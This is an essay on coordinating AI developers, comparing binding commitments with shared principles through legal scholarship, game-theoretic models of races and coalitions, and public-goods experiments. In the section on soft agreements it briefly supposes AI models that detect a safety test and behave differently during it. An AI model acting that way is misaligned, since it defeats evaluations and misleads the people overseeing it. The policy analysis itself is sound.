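# Binding commitments or shared principles: how AI developers can best be coordinated

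## Two ways to coordinate AI developers

Companies that build advanced AI and the governments that deal with them can coordinate developers in two main ways. They can agree on specific measures one at a time and make them binding, or they can endorse broad principles and let each party work out how to follow them. Negotiators and scholars have debated similar choices for decades, mostly in other areas, such as trade, weapons and protecting the ozone layer.

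Examples of a specific measure and of broad principles for AI appeared on consecutive days in December 2026. On 3 December six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, accepted dates for safety steps they had promised in a White House accord that September. One step was to hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). On 4 December King Charles hosted the London launch of the ten Dumfries House Principles, which several of the same companies had helped to develop. One of the ten, quoted in LBC's *King warns ‘little time to lose’ to protect humanity from AI threats*, is that AI "should be safe, honest, and transparent by design".

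The promise to hire an auditor is a discrete commitment because it names one specific action, so an outsider could tell whether the company took it. On New Year's Day, anyone with access to the contract will know. No such date exists for checking whether a company has made its AI honest by design. The two texts differ in how specific their wording is, but neither creates a legal duty. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that the dated pledges remain voluntary, and *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026) disclaims any intention to prescribe a regulatory system.

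### Why developers need coordination

A developer that spends three extra months testing a model bears the cost of wages, idle computers and customers lost to rivals. But if the testing prevents a serious accident, most of the people it protects are not the developer's shareholders.

Suppose that each of ten developers could run a testing programme that costs $100 million and prevents $300 million of expected harm, and that the harm would fall evenly on the ten. A developer that tests alone spends $100 million to avoid $30 million of harm to itself, so it does not test. If all ten test, each spends $100 million and avoids $300 million of harm. All of them prefer the second outcome, but none has a reason to go first. If most of the harm would instead fall on people outside the industry, even an agreement among all ten might cost the developers more than it saved them, which is one reason to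 involve governments.

Some safety work is profitable without any agreement, because buyers will pay for a model that does not delete their files. And some coordination involves no temptation to cheat. Developers who want to exchange accident reports need a common format, and once they have one, nobody gains by using another. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) observes that precise but non-binding standards often work for such problems, because each party wants to follow the standard as long as it expects the others to. The testing programme is harder to coordinate, because each developer does best when the others test and it does not.

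### Three choices that people run together

Deciding between binding commitments and shared principles involves three choices: whether the agreement creates a legal duty, whether its wording is specific or broad, and whether the parties settle one measure at a time or a whole package.

*The Concept of Legalization* describes agreements along three dimensions. **Obligation** is the extent to which a rule legally binds the parties. **Precision** is how unambiguously the rule defines what they must do. **Delegation** is the extent to which the parties have authorized a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret the rule, apply it, settle disputes or make further rules. Each dimension is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others.

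When people ask whether an agreement has any force, they usually mean whether it creates a legal obligation. A state that breaks a binding promise and causes injury owes reparation, which the injured state can seek through legal procedures or proportionate retaliation. Breaking a non-binding promise leads to reproach and political pressure. President Trump called the White House accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), which in legal terms means it is not binding. Even a treaty can impose only weak obligations. The UN climate convention requires parties to act only after considering their own "priorities, objectives, and circumstances", and most arms control treaties let a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

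Abbott and colleagues left open how much legal force changes behaviour, particularly where no court or agency enforces the rule. They pointed to the care that states take in framing agreements, which suggests that diplomats believe legal force matters, though the diplomats could be wrong.

Precision is easier to recognise. "Do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour" is precise, unlike "do not drive recklessly". Plenty of binding treaty language is imprecise. The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges its parties "to pursue negotiations in good faith" towards nuclear disarmament, and they have been able to disagree for half a century about whether they are doing so. Past a certain point, vagueness weakens an obligation because nobody can assess compliance with it. According to the US State Department's manual, very general wording is often a sign that the parties did not intend a legal duty.

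Delegation determines who decides what vague terms mean. The Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids conspiracies "in restraint of trade", a phrase that few managers could apply unaided. It still functions as hard law because courts have had more than a century to work out what it covers. Between states, such courts are rarer and governments seldom use them, so the parties bound by a vague norm usually interpret it themselves. Similarly, each developer that endorses the Dumfries House Principles decides for itself what honesty by design requires.

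Verification, the means by which others can check that a party has kept its commitment, is a separate choice from whether an agreement is binding. Guzman (2003), a legal scholar, treats the formal treaty, mandatory dispute settlement and monitoring as separate devices, each of which gives parties more to lose by breaking an agreement. Negotiators can therefore use some of these devices without the others to make an agreement more credible, for example by adding inspectors to a non-binding agreement or signing a treaty without them.

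"Hard law" and "soft law" are common labels for combinations of these ingredients. Hard law is legally binding and usually precise, with some authority to apply it. Soft law lacks legal force, precision, or an authority to apply it, so the label covers some very different agreements. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer was binding but mostly exhortation, while the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and human rights, was moderately precise and expressly not binding. Calling an agreement soft therefore tells a reader little unless the missing ingredient is also named. "Hard" does not mean "better" either, because Abbott and colleagues deliberately left a rule's strictness and its effects out of their definition, so that one could ask whether hard law changes behaviour without assuming the answer.

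With delegation set aside, binding and specific combine in four ways, and AI governance has an example of each.

| | Specific | Broad |
|---|---|---|
| **Binding** | The duty under the EU's AI Act, a statute of 2024, to notify the European Commission within two weeks when a model passes a set amount of training computation | The Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, for parties that ratify it once it is in force |
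| **Not binding** | Six companies' promise to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | The Dumfries House Principles |

People usually compare the top left cell with the bottom right and skip the other two, which makes it easy to confuse the case for clear wording with the case for legal force. For example, the complaint that the Dumfries House Principles are too vague to check is a reason to write them more precisely, but it isn't by itself a reason to put them in a statute.

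The choice between negotiating one measure and negotiating a package concerns the agenda and falls outside the three dimensions. A package lets parties accept terms they dislike in exchange for terms they want. The agreements that created the World Trade Organization were a package, so a state that wanted the tariff rules also had to accept the rules on intellectual property. A single measure is quicker to settle, and its failure does not block other measures, but a party that dislikes it cannot be offered something else in return.

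Agreeing in stages can avoid part of this problem. A framework convention is a treaty that sets general aims and a procedure for later talks; separate agreements, called protocols, then add specific duties. For the ozone layer, the Vienna Convention came first, in 1985, and the Montreal Protocol followed in 1987 with what Abbott and colleagues class as precise and elaborate binding rules. Both treaties were binding, but the protocol was more precise.

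Coordination can also start with voluntary principles that are later codified, or turned into law. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states that is separate from the EU, considered something like this for AI. *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) describes the study that preceded the Council's convention. The study proposed nine principles and priorities, which would create rights and obligations once legislators had codified them.

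### Who can be bound

A treaty binds states, and a company such as OpenAI cannot ratify one. For a treaty to change what a developer does, a government has to sign it, ratify it (formally accept the legal duty), and, in most countries, pass or use a domestic law that puts a duty on companies. An agency or court then has to apply that law. A failure at any of these steps can keep the treaty from affecting the company.

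The Council of Europe convention gives governments considerable discretion in how they apply it to companies. Article 3 requires each party to apply the convention to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, including developers that sell to the public, a party must "address risks and impacts" in a manner that conforms with the convention's object and purpose, and must declare how it will do so.

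The declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* vary accordingly. The EU will rely mainly on its AI Act. Norway undertakes to apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors. Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any measure. Of the 21 signatories in the database in October 2026, only the EU had ratified. The United States had signed but not ratified, and China was not listed. Most frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability, are based in those two countries. American developers that sell in Europe must obey the AI Act there, but they would have to do so even without the convention.

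Companies can also bind themselves by contract. A developer could promise a government customer, an insurer or a rival that it will run certain tests before each release, and the other party could sue if it did not. Usually only the parties to a contract can enforce it, so the contract protects the public only if one of them is willing to sue. Contracts between rivals also raise the Sherman Act problem again, because an agreement among competitors to hold back a product can look very much like a restraint of trade.

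A public promise is easier to make than a contract and easier to abandon. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, developers promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do if they find them. Other developers cannot enforce such a promise as a contract, although a consumer protection agency may sometimes be able to treat breaking it as deception.

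### What "works" could mean

People who disagree about which kind of agreement works better are often measuring different things. The easiest thing to measure is participation, or how many of the parties that matter have joined. Non-binding agreements have an advantage here. K4DD's *Shaping the Future of AI* (2025), a survey of international AI agreements, argues that they attract more participants because they carry no built-in penalty for breaking them. Its leading example is the recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, which applies to all 194 member states. The survey calls this recommendation theoretically among the most effective instruments because so many states adopted it. That does not follow, because the lack of a penalty, which makes joining easy, is also a reason to doubt that joining changes much.

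Compliance, meaning whether parties do what they agreed, can be just as misleading a test. In an example from Abbott and colleagues, drivers who normally do 50 miles per hour comply perfectly with a limit of 55 without slowing down, while a sign reading "drive slowly" might bring them down to 40. The limit lacks depth, which is how far an agreement makes parties depart from what they would have done without it. Depth is hard to measure because what they would have done is a guess. It is also easy to confuse with precision. The promise to hire an auditor by 31 December is precise, but, as Stan points out, it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, and it requires very little change from a company that already meant to hire one.

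Participation, depth and compliance matter because they affect risk, and how they affect it depends on the danger. Suppose ten developers each add two weeks of testing under one agreement, while under another, four developers each add eight weeks and the other six add none. The second agreement produces more testing, 32 weeks against 20. It is better if the danger grows with the total amount of careless work, but the first may be better if a single careless developer can cause the catastrophe, because the second leaves six developers as careless as before. Neither helps if developers test for the wrong thing. For the gravest AI risks, nobody can measure an agreement's effect from past accidents, so most evidence concerns participation, depth and compliance, and any conclusion about safety relies on argument from those measures.

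Speed matters more for AI than it did for ozone, because a rule that takes years to negotiate may describe models that nobody still uses. The binding route looks slow. The Council of Europe gave a committee the task of examining a legal framework for AI in September 2019. The resulting convention opened for signature in September 2024 and got its first ratification in May 2026, more than six and a half years after the committee was given its task. The White House accord, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* dates to 29 September 2026, had its first deadlines nine weeks later. This comparison somewhat overstates the accord's advantage, because the accord had only six signatories to satisfy and left open the questions that could be expected to take longest to negotiate, such as who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply.

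## What strategic models predict about strict and loose agreements

Game theorists analyse an agreement by writing down what each party gains or loses by keeping it, then working out whether anyone would do better by cheating or staying out. These models can show which features of an agreement discourage cheating and which discourage staying out, but theorists usually invent the numbers, so they cannot use the models to estimate how likely a real developer is to cheat.

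### When a shared statement is enough

Two developers that want to exchange accident reports only need to agree on a format, because once they have, neither gains by using a different one. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, call the chosen format a focal point and argue that any method of choosing one will produce compliance, though a non-binding text may take less bureaucratic effort than a treaty. The text must be specific, because two developers that have both endorsed "timely and transparent reporting" can still produce incompatible reports.

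Little changes if each developer prefers its own format. They may argue for months over which to adopt, but once they have chosen one, any developer that switches alone loses the benefit of matching.

Now suppose the same two developers decide every quarter whether to finish testing their latest model before training a stronger one (restrain) or to start training it immediately (race). A's payoff comes first in each cell.

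| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. A therefore races whatever it expects B to do, and B reasons the same way. This is the prisoners' dilemma, in which they end up with 1 each when they could have had 3. If the developers faced the choice only once, a joint declaration in favour of restraint would not change what either of them does, however clearly they worded it.

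### How long a breach stays hidden

Developers choose repeatedly between restraint and racing, so each can punish the other for racing. Suppose both promise restraint, and each will race permanently once it learns that the other has broken the promise. Whether the promise holds depends on how much they value future payoffs. The discount factor, δ, is the weight a developer gives to a payoff one period from now relative to the same payoff today. With a δ of 0.9, a payoff of 1 next quarter is worth 0.9 now. Impatience lowers δ, and so does the belief that the race may be over by next quarter.

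Suppose a breach goes unnoticed for k periods. In each of those periods, the cheater gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. After that, both developers race, so the cheater gets 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2 in every later period. Because the gain and loss per period are equal, cheating brings no net gain only if the developer gives the periods after discovery at least as much total weight as the periods before it. With discounting, this means δᵏ ≥ 1/2.

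For a developer to keep the agreement, the discount factor δ has to be at least 0.5 if a breach is detected after one period, 0.84 if after four, and 0.94 if after twelve. A developer that would keep a promise its rivals could check every quarter may therefore break the same promise if they could check it only once a year.

Vague wording makes k larger. Rivals can spot a missed deadline as soon as it passes, but if a developer has promised only to "test responsibly", the first sign of a breach may be an accident or a leak. Its rivals then have to decide whether its testing was responsible before they know whether to retaliate. Vague wording can also produce false alarms, which are harmful if one suspected breach ends cooperation for good.

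Precise wording does not help if nobody can observe whether the parties comply. A promise about what happens inside a data centre can be clear and still take years to check. Dai writes that, in the account of international institutions that became standard after the mid-1980s, institutions contribute mainly by providing information about compliance, which parties need to reciprocate or to judge one another's reputations. The treaty organisation for nuclear non-proliferation, for example, carries out its own inspections.

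In the same model, a legal penalty can make up for slow detection, but it may have to be large. A developer with a δ of 0.7 keeps its promise without a fine if a breach would be detected after one period. If detection takes four periods, the developer cheats unless the fine imposed on discovery is at least 14.4, nearly five times what it earns in a quarter of mutual restraint. A court would also need proof of the breach, and the wording that delayed detection would make the breach harder to prove.

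Permanent retaliation is the harshest punishment available in this game. If the developers forgive each other after two periods of racing, the promise holds only if δ is at least 0.62, even when they notice a breach at once. If they forgive after one period, the promise never holds, because the cheater's gain of 2 now outweighs a loss of 2 later.

### Who joins

With two developers, either can end the deal by walking away. In a larger group, however, a developer can stay out and still benefit from the others' restraint. Suppose there are six developers, and each one that restrains itself loses 2.5 but gives all six, itself included, a gain of 1. No developer would restrain itself alone. Those that join an agreement decide together, and they restrain themselves if that leaves them better off than if nobody did.

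| Developers that restrain | Each of them nets | Each of the others gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 6 | 3.5 | – |

Three of the six developers join. If one of them left, the remaining two would lose by restraining themselves, so they would stop, and the one that left would get 0 instead of 0.5. If a fourth joined, its payoff would fall from 3 to 1.5. Economists call such an agreement self-enforcing, because no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. Each outsider gets six times as much as a member. Although the agreement stops at three members, each developer would get 3.5 if all six joined, which is more than even the outsiders get now.

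The example is a simple model similar to those the economist Scott Barrett built for environmental treaties. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) found that such agreements achieve little when many countries share a resource. *A Theory of International Co-operation* (Barrett, 1998) proved that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation this way, but that the maximum depends on the problem, ranging from fewer than three countries to 200 or more.

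In the six-developer example, the agreement needs more members than the cost of restraint divided by the benefit each developer gets from one member's restraint. With a cost of 2.5 and a benefit of 1, it needs three members. With a benefit of only 0.45, it needs six, so every developer joins, but each gains just 0.2 on net. Full participation can therefore be a sign that members gain little from the agreement.

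It is unclear how far this result applies to real agreements. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, observe that the consensus about small coalitions rests on examples with particular formulas for costs and benefits. (Economists have used the same kind of game to study cartels and research spillovers between firms, which are closer to the situation of AI developers than national emissions are.) Other models predict larger coalitions. Harstad and Kessler (2024), in *Present Bias in Politics and Self–Committing Treaties*, find that more countries join when governments sign partly to constrain their successors, especially where politics is unstable and polarized. A chief executive who expects to come under pressure later might similarly want a binding pledge.

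*A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) finds that undemanding agreements, in which members cooperate only in part, can also attract more members. The six-developer example shows one way this could work. Suppose members give each other's benefits only 35 percent of the weight they give their own. A group of six still restrains, because each member counts 1 for itself and 0.35 for each of the other five, and the total of 2.75 exceeds the cost. In a group of five the total is only 2.4, so the group stops restraining. Each of the six knows that its departure would end the agreement, so all of them stay and each nets 3.5. However, the threat to stop may not be credible, because the remaining five would net 2.5 each if they kept restraining. A developer that guessed they would do so could safely leave.

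A legally binding agreement can make its three members keep their commitments, but it does not bind developers that never signed. A government with jurisdiction over all six developers could pass a statute that binds them all. When developers work under several governments, those governments face the same problem of getting each other to take part.

### Whether high compliance means much

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue that the high compliance people often cite in defence of non-binding or weakly enforced agreements may mean that the parties promised very little. Governments choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to see broken. Similarly, an orchestra with little time to rehearse picks easier pieces and so makes few mistakes.

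The formal argument is a repeated game between two countries that each set tariffs of 100 percent if they have no treaty. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent holds if a cheater can expect two periods of retaliation. Deeper cuts need longer retaliation, because the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from the treaty. Even if the countries are patient, with a discount factor (δ) of 0.95, and retaliation lasts forever, the deepest cut that holds is 37.19 percent. If they agreed to cut tariffs by only 5 percent, an observer would see perfect compliance and hardly any retaliation, and might wrongly conclude that retaliation didn't matter.

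Downs and colleagues were arguing against what they call the managerial school, whose members treat breaches as problems for the parties to manage together and see little use in punishment. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that states seldom break treaties on purpose. They think most apparent breaches occur because the treaty is ambiguous, the state cannot carry it out, or the required change takes years and critics have judged too early.

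Governments are often unable to comply with a treaty that aims to change what companies do. After the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, even though both governments were about as willing and able to control such exports as any. Fines would not have improved either government's ability to enforce its export controls.

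Ambiguity can also encourage parties to deliberately test an agreement's limits. The 1972 missile defence treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union required early-warning radars to be along the edge of each country's territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres inside its border, where it was debatable whether they were on the edge, and the United States did nothing. The Soviet Union then built one near Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Chayes and Chayes mention speculation that American silence about the earlier radars had encouraged this. The Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. In terms of the repeated game, the vague wording let the Soviet Union cheat a little at a time, at distances where nobody could be certain it had cheated.

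A more detailed agreement is not always harder to evade, because a long list of prohibitions suggests that anything missing from it is allowed, and lawyers look for the gaps. The GATT, the main postwar trade agreement, banned import quotas, so when American steelmakers wanted protection from Japanese imports, the Nixon administration arranged for Japanese producers to limit their own sales "voluntarily". Similarly, an AI rule that applies only above a set amount of training computation could lead developers to train just below that amount. Because detailed rules can leave such gaps, Chayes and Chayes see a place for broad standards, provided that the parties have some confidence in whoever applies them.

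Downs and colleagues accept that ambiguity and incapacity exist, but deny that they explain the breaches that matter most. Hardly anyone claimed that European subsidies for wheat flour and pasta, which broke the same trade agreement, came from a misunderstanding. Governments were responding to domestic interest groups. When trade rules later became stricter, governments strengthened enforcement too. A country that lost a dispute under the GATT could block the ruling, whereas a World Trade Organization ruling stands unless every member rejects it.

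Both camps cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and discharges ran from three to more than thirty times the legal limit. Negotiators then switched to requiring tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. One explanation is that inspectors can check a ship's tanks in port but cannot watch what it discharges at sea. Another, from Downs and colleagues, is that ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Because the negotiators made violations easier to detect and easier to punish at the same time, the case cannot show how much each change contributed.

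Neither side could prove its general claim. Chayes and Chayes describe states' tendency to comply as a working assumption, because nobody can count all the occasions on which a state might have broken a treaty. Downs and colleagues concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined, and that some deep agreements work with little enforcement.

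The disagreement matters less once it is clear how much a developer would gain by breaking a promise. A developer that fails to name a safety contact for other companies has probably overlooked or misread the promise, and a reminder will do more than a fine. A developer that has promised to hold back a finished model while rivals sell theirs may understand the promise and still want to break it. A good record of keeping easy promises is therefore weak evidence about how developers would treat promises they have strong reasons to break.

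### Reasons to leave a promise soft

Even so, parties may have good reason not to make a demanding promise binding. Soft agreements are usually easier to reach. They leave each party more control over its own affairs, and parties with different aims can sign the same text. They also suit problems that nobody yet understands, since a party that cannot foresee how burdensome a rule will be has reason to fear being bound by it.

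Guzman and Meyer doubt that caution explains this. A soft agreement makes it easier for a party to escape its own promise, but also for everyone else to escape theirs, so it may leave a cautious party more exposed. Guzman and Meyer offer two better explanations. In both, "soft" means non-binding, however precise the text is.

Penalties can deter breaches of an agreement, but they add to the losses when breaches occur. A state that breaks a treaty loses reputation and may suffer retaliation, and usually nobody else gains what it loses. Suppose that each breach of a soft agreement causes the parties a combined loss of 4 and that breaches happen 30 percent of the time, for an expected loss of 1.2. Making the agreement binding adds a penalty that raises the loss per breach to 7. If this reduces breaches to 10 percent, the expected loss falls to 0.7, and the parties should make the agreement binding.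 If it reduces breaches only to 20 percent, the expected loss rises to 1.4, and they should keep the agreement soft. Penalties prevent few breaches caused by incapacity, so the more breaches have this cause, as Chayes and Chayes argue many do, the stronger the case for soft law.

Their other explanation is that a party may depart from a rule to change it. Suppose developers have agreed to run a particular safety test, and one of them discovers that models can detect the test and behave differently during it. Under a soft agreement, that developer can switch to a better test and hope that the others follow. If the agreement is binding, it has to keep running a bad test, break the rule, or persuade everyone to amend it. But under a soft agreement, another developer could also drop the test to save money and describe this as an improvement. Soft law therefore makes sense when the parties expect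 the gains from honest revisions to exceed the losses from self-serving ones.

Parties that want a binding promise can also deal with uncertainty by setting an expiry date. *Contracting around International Uncertainty* finds, in a random sample of international agreements, that expiry dates are more common where states face more uncertainty and dislike risk more. A developer that would refuse a permanent testing duty might accept one that lapses after a year. Parties can also write broad binding terms and give someone authority to interpret them, although they must then trust the interpreter.

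Binding agreements also have an advantage after they are signed. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Proposal for a Global Solution*, note that hard law makes promises more credible and lowers later costs because it limits attempts to reopen the terms through renegotiation, persuasion or pressure. A soft agreement may be quick to sign but take years of argument to maintain.

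### Packages and small steps

Negotiators also have to choose between single measures and packages. Suppose two developers, A and B, are considering a rule on outside security inspections and a rule on publishing accident reports. The inspection rule is worth +4 to A and −1 to B. The reporting rule is worth −1 to A and +4 to B. If they negotiate the rules separately, B rejects inspections and A rejects reporting, so neither gains anything. If they adopt both as a package, each gains 3.

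They could try to make the same trade in sequence, with B accepting inspections now in return for A's promise to accept reporting next year. But once B has accepted inspections, keeping the promise would lower A's payoff by 1. Putting both rules into force on the same day removes this problem and gives each side something to withdraw later. If the payoffs recur every quarter, A could drop its own concession and get 4 instead of 3 for one quarter, but B would then withdraw too and A would get nothing after that. A does at least as well by keeping the bargain if its δ is at least 0.25.

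A package can fail because of a single rule. If a third rule worth +1 to A and −5 to B is added, the whole package is worth −2 to B, so B rejects all of it, including the two rules both sides wanted. When only one measure is on the table, a side payment can sometimes replace a package. A could pay B 2 to accept inspections, leaving A with 2 and B with 1. Governments compensate each other with concessions. In a hypothetical case from Guzman and Meyer, the United States gets stricter environmental standards from Mexico by treating illegal immigrants better.

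Bargaining theorists have argued since the 1950s that dividing a single measure into small parts can help when the parties don't trust each other. Suppose two developers each hold twelve batches of records about security weaknesses. A developer loses 1 by handing over a batch and gains 2 by receiving one. If they exchange everything at once, each gains 12 if both are honest. A developer that takes the other's records and sends none gains 24, and the other loses 12. If they exchange one batch a month, a cheater gains only 1 more that month than it would by being honest and loses the rest of the exchange, while the other developer loses only 1. Each month without cheating also gives each developer evidence that the other values the arrangement.

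But both know that the twelfth batch is the last, so neither has a reason to send it. If both expect that, neither has a reason to send the eleventh, and so on back to the first. Small steps build trust only if the parties expect further dealings or don't know which exchange will be the last. Some measures are also hard to divide into small steps. A developer can delay a model by two weeks and then by four, but it can't release a fifth of the model's weights before deciding whether to release the rest.

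Treaty negotiators often keep all parties involved and add obligations gradually, as they did for the ozone layer with a framework convention and then a protocol. Chayes and Chayes also cite the European convention on cross-border air pollution, which started in 1979 as a general agreement to cooperate. Its parties added limits on sulphur dioxide in 1985 and on nitrogen oxides in 1988.

Downs and colleagues tentatively suggest almost the opposite. They would start with a few parties that will rarely need to break the rules and have them agree to something demanding. The deeper cooperation might more than make up for the missing members. However, they say they don't know whether parties have to choose between ambitious terms and broad membership.

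In the six-developer example, an outsider that joins the group loses 2.5 and gains 1 from its own restraint, so it ends up 1.5 worse off. If members shared a benefit only with each other, such as warnings about attacks, and it was worth more than 1.5 to each of them, every outsider would want to join. Without such a benefit, the founders could wait a long time for a fourth member.

### Pledges with penalties in an AI race

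*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) combines several of these ideas in a model of an AI race. Two developers compete for a large prize over many rounds. In each round, a developer can take safety precautions, which cost money, or skip them and move faster. A developer that wins after skipping them risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings.

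How the developers ought to behave depends on the risk of disaster. Suppose skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. When the risk is below 33 percent, two careless developers do better on average than two careful ones, because the extra speed more than makes up for the occasional loss. Between 33 and 78 percent, both would do better by being careful, but carelessness still spreads because a careless developer beats a careful one to the prize. Above 78 percent, carelessness is so likely to end badly that caution spreads without any agreement.

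Han and colleagues model which strategies become common among 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing well. Players can punish anyone who skips precautions by slowing that player down. When punishment is effective and burdens the punisher little, it also discourages players from skipping precautions in low-risk races, where the extra speed is worth the risk. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only in dangerous races, but early in a technology's life it may not know which races those are.

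In the next version of the model, players can pledge before the race to take precautions. The pledge takes effect only if both players make it, and only a player that pledges and then skips precautions can be punished. In low-risk races, most players now decline to pledge and race openly, without penalty. When risk is in the lower part of the middle range, the most common strategy is to pledge, keep the pledge and punish anyone who breaks it. At higher risks, most players take precautions without pledging. Results are similar when an outside institution does the punishing.

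Players choose whether to pledge, but breaking the pledge carries a penalty. The penalty has to slow the offender much more than the punisher. If it slows both equally, some players pledge falsely and get away with it. Refusing to pledge isn't an advantage in the middle range, because players who keep their pledges take precautions only with partners who have also pledged.

Some of the model's assumptions make voluntary pledges look better than they would in a real race. Each player sees at once whether the other has skipped precautions, which corresponds to a delay of one period in the repeated game. A disaster also hurts only the careless winner, so the model counts all the gains from speed in low-risk races but none of the harm to the public. If a disaster also did other people harm worth nine times the value of the prize, carelessness would stop being worthwhile overall at a risk of about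 3 percent instead of 33. At risks between those two figures, players who declined to pledge would benefit themselves but harm everyone else.

The third assumption is that players meet in pairs. Han and colleagues expect the same broad results with more players, but larger groups make free-riding possible. A developer that refuses to pledge in a pair loses the other's restraint, while one of six that refuses may still benefit from the restraint of three others, as in the participation example. A pledge that took effect only once all six had signed would prevent this, though any one of them could then hold out for better terms.

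## Laboratory experiments on pledges and enforceable agreements

Most game-theoretic models assume that each party does whatever benefits it most. Experimenters can test this by having people play similar games for real money, changing one rule at a time. Many use a version of the public-goods game, such as one in which four players each receive €10 and privately decide how much of it to put into a common fund. Every euro in the fund pays €0.40 to each player, so the group gets back €1.60 but the player who put it in gets back only €0.40. If everyone puts in everything, each ends up with €16, and if everyone keeps their money, each has €10. But a player who keeps the €10 while the other three put in everything ends up with €22.

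Real players usually contribute something, even though a purely selfish player would contribute nothing regardless of what anyone had promised. Experimenters want to know which kinds of promise make people contribute more.

### Talk, with and without fines

Hobbes wrote that covenants without the sword are but words. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested this idea with a game that resembles a shared fishery. Eight players each divided a stock of tokens between a safe investment and a common resource, which paid less per token as the group put more in. The group earned most if it put 36 tokens into the resource. A group of selfish players would put in 64, and groups that could not communicate put in even more.

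In another version, the players could meet face to face before making their decisions in private. Nothing enforced their agreements, and each player learned only the group's total, so cheaters stayed anonymous. Joint earnings still rose substantially. In many rounds everyone kept the agreement, and when the total was too high, the players scolded the unknown offender at their next meeting.

Fines without talk worked less well. Players could pay a fee to fine someone else, and they often did, mostly to fine people who had overused the resource. The fines led the group to use the resource better, but players spent so much on them that net earnings fell. A few fines looked like revenge by players who had been fined themselves.

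Groups that could talk and then chose to set up their own system of fines did best, earning 90 percent of the possible maximum even after subtracting the fines. But the groups that chose fines may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the figure probably overstates what fines would achieve in a reluctant group.

A weakly enforced rule imposed from outside can work less well than letting people talk. Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis (2000) ran a similar game with Colombian villagers who depended on local forests. In five villages, the players could talk to each other. In five others, a rule limited each player to the harvest that was best for the group, with a one in sixteen chance of inspection each round and a penalty for anyone caught over the limit. The villagers under the rule harvested more than those who could only talk, even though the rule was binding and precise.

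Dannenberg and Martinsson ran public-goods experiments with members of forest user groups in Ethiopia and Nepal, who had long depended on one another, and found that non-binding agreements had only a weak effect. In the classroom experiments described in *The Value of Non-Binding Announcements in Public Goods Experiments*, announcements helped most when players saw both what each person had promised and what that person then invested.

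Pledges can also be too demanding. Dannenberg (2016), in *Non-binding agreements in public goods experiments*, compared agreements on full cooperation with agreements on a minimum contribution. When players could not punish each other, the minimum worked better because groups were more likely both to agree on it and to keep to it. Groups did agree on full cooperation early in the game, but some members then broke the agreement. Downs and colleagues warned that good compliance may only mean that an agreement requires little, but Dannenberg's result suggests that, without enforcement, a less demanding agreement can sometimes achieve more.

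### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, found that fear of catastrophe keeps players to their promises only if they know where the danger starts. Advocates of AI agreements often hope that the same fear will keep developers to theirs.

In one experiment, 400 German students played in groups of ten. Each player could contribute up to twenty poker chips, of which the first ten cost €0.10 each and the rest €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. In the simplest version, every member lost €15 unless the group contributed at least 150 chips. Before contributing, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither the proposal nor the pledge was binding.

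When players know that the threshold is 150 chips, such a pledge needs almost no outside enforcement. If the others each contribute 15 chips, a player who contributes only ten saves €5 but loses €15.25, because the group misses the threshold and everyone pays the penalty.

In another version, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the number after everyone had contributed. Each chip beyond the hundredth cut the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This saved the player who bought it €0.15 in expected losses, on top of the usual €0.05. Because the chip cost that player €1 but was worth €2 to the group as a whole, the players were back in a prisoners' dilemma.

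| Average per group of ten | Threshold known | Threshold uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Target proposed | 152 chips | 166 chips |
| Total pledged | 147 chips | 158 chips |
| Total contributed | 151 chips | 77 chips |
| Groups that avoided the loss | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

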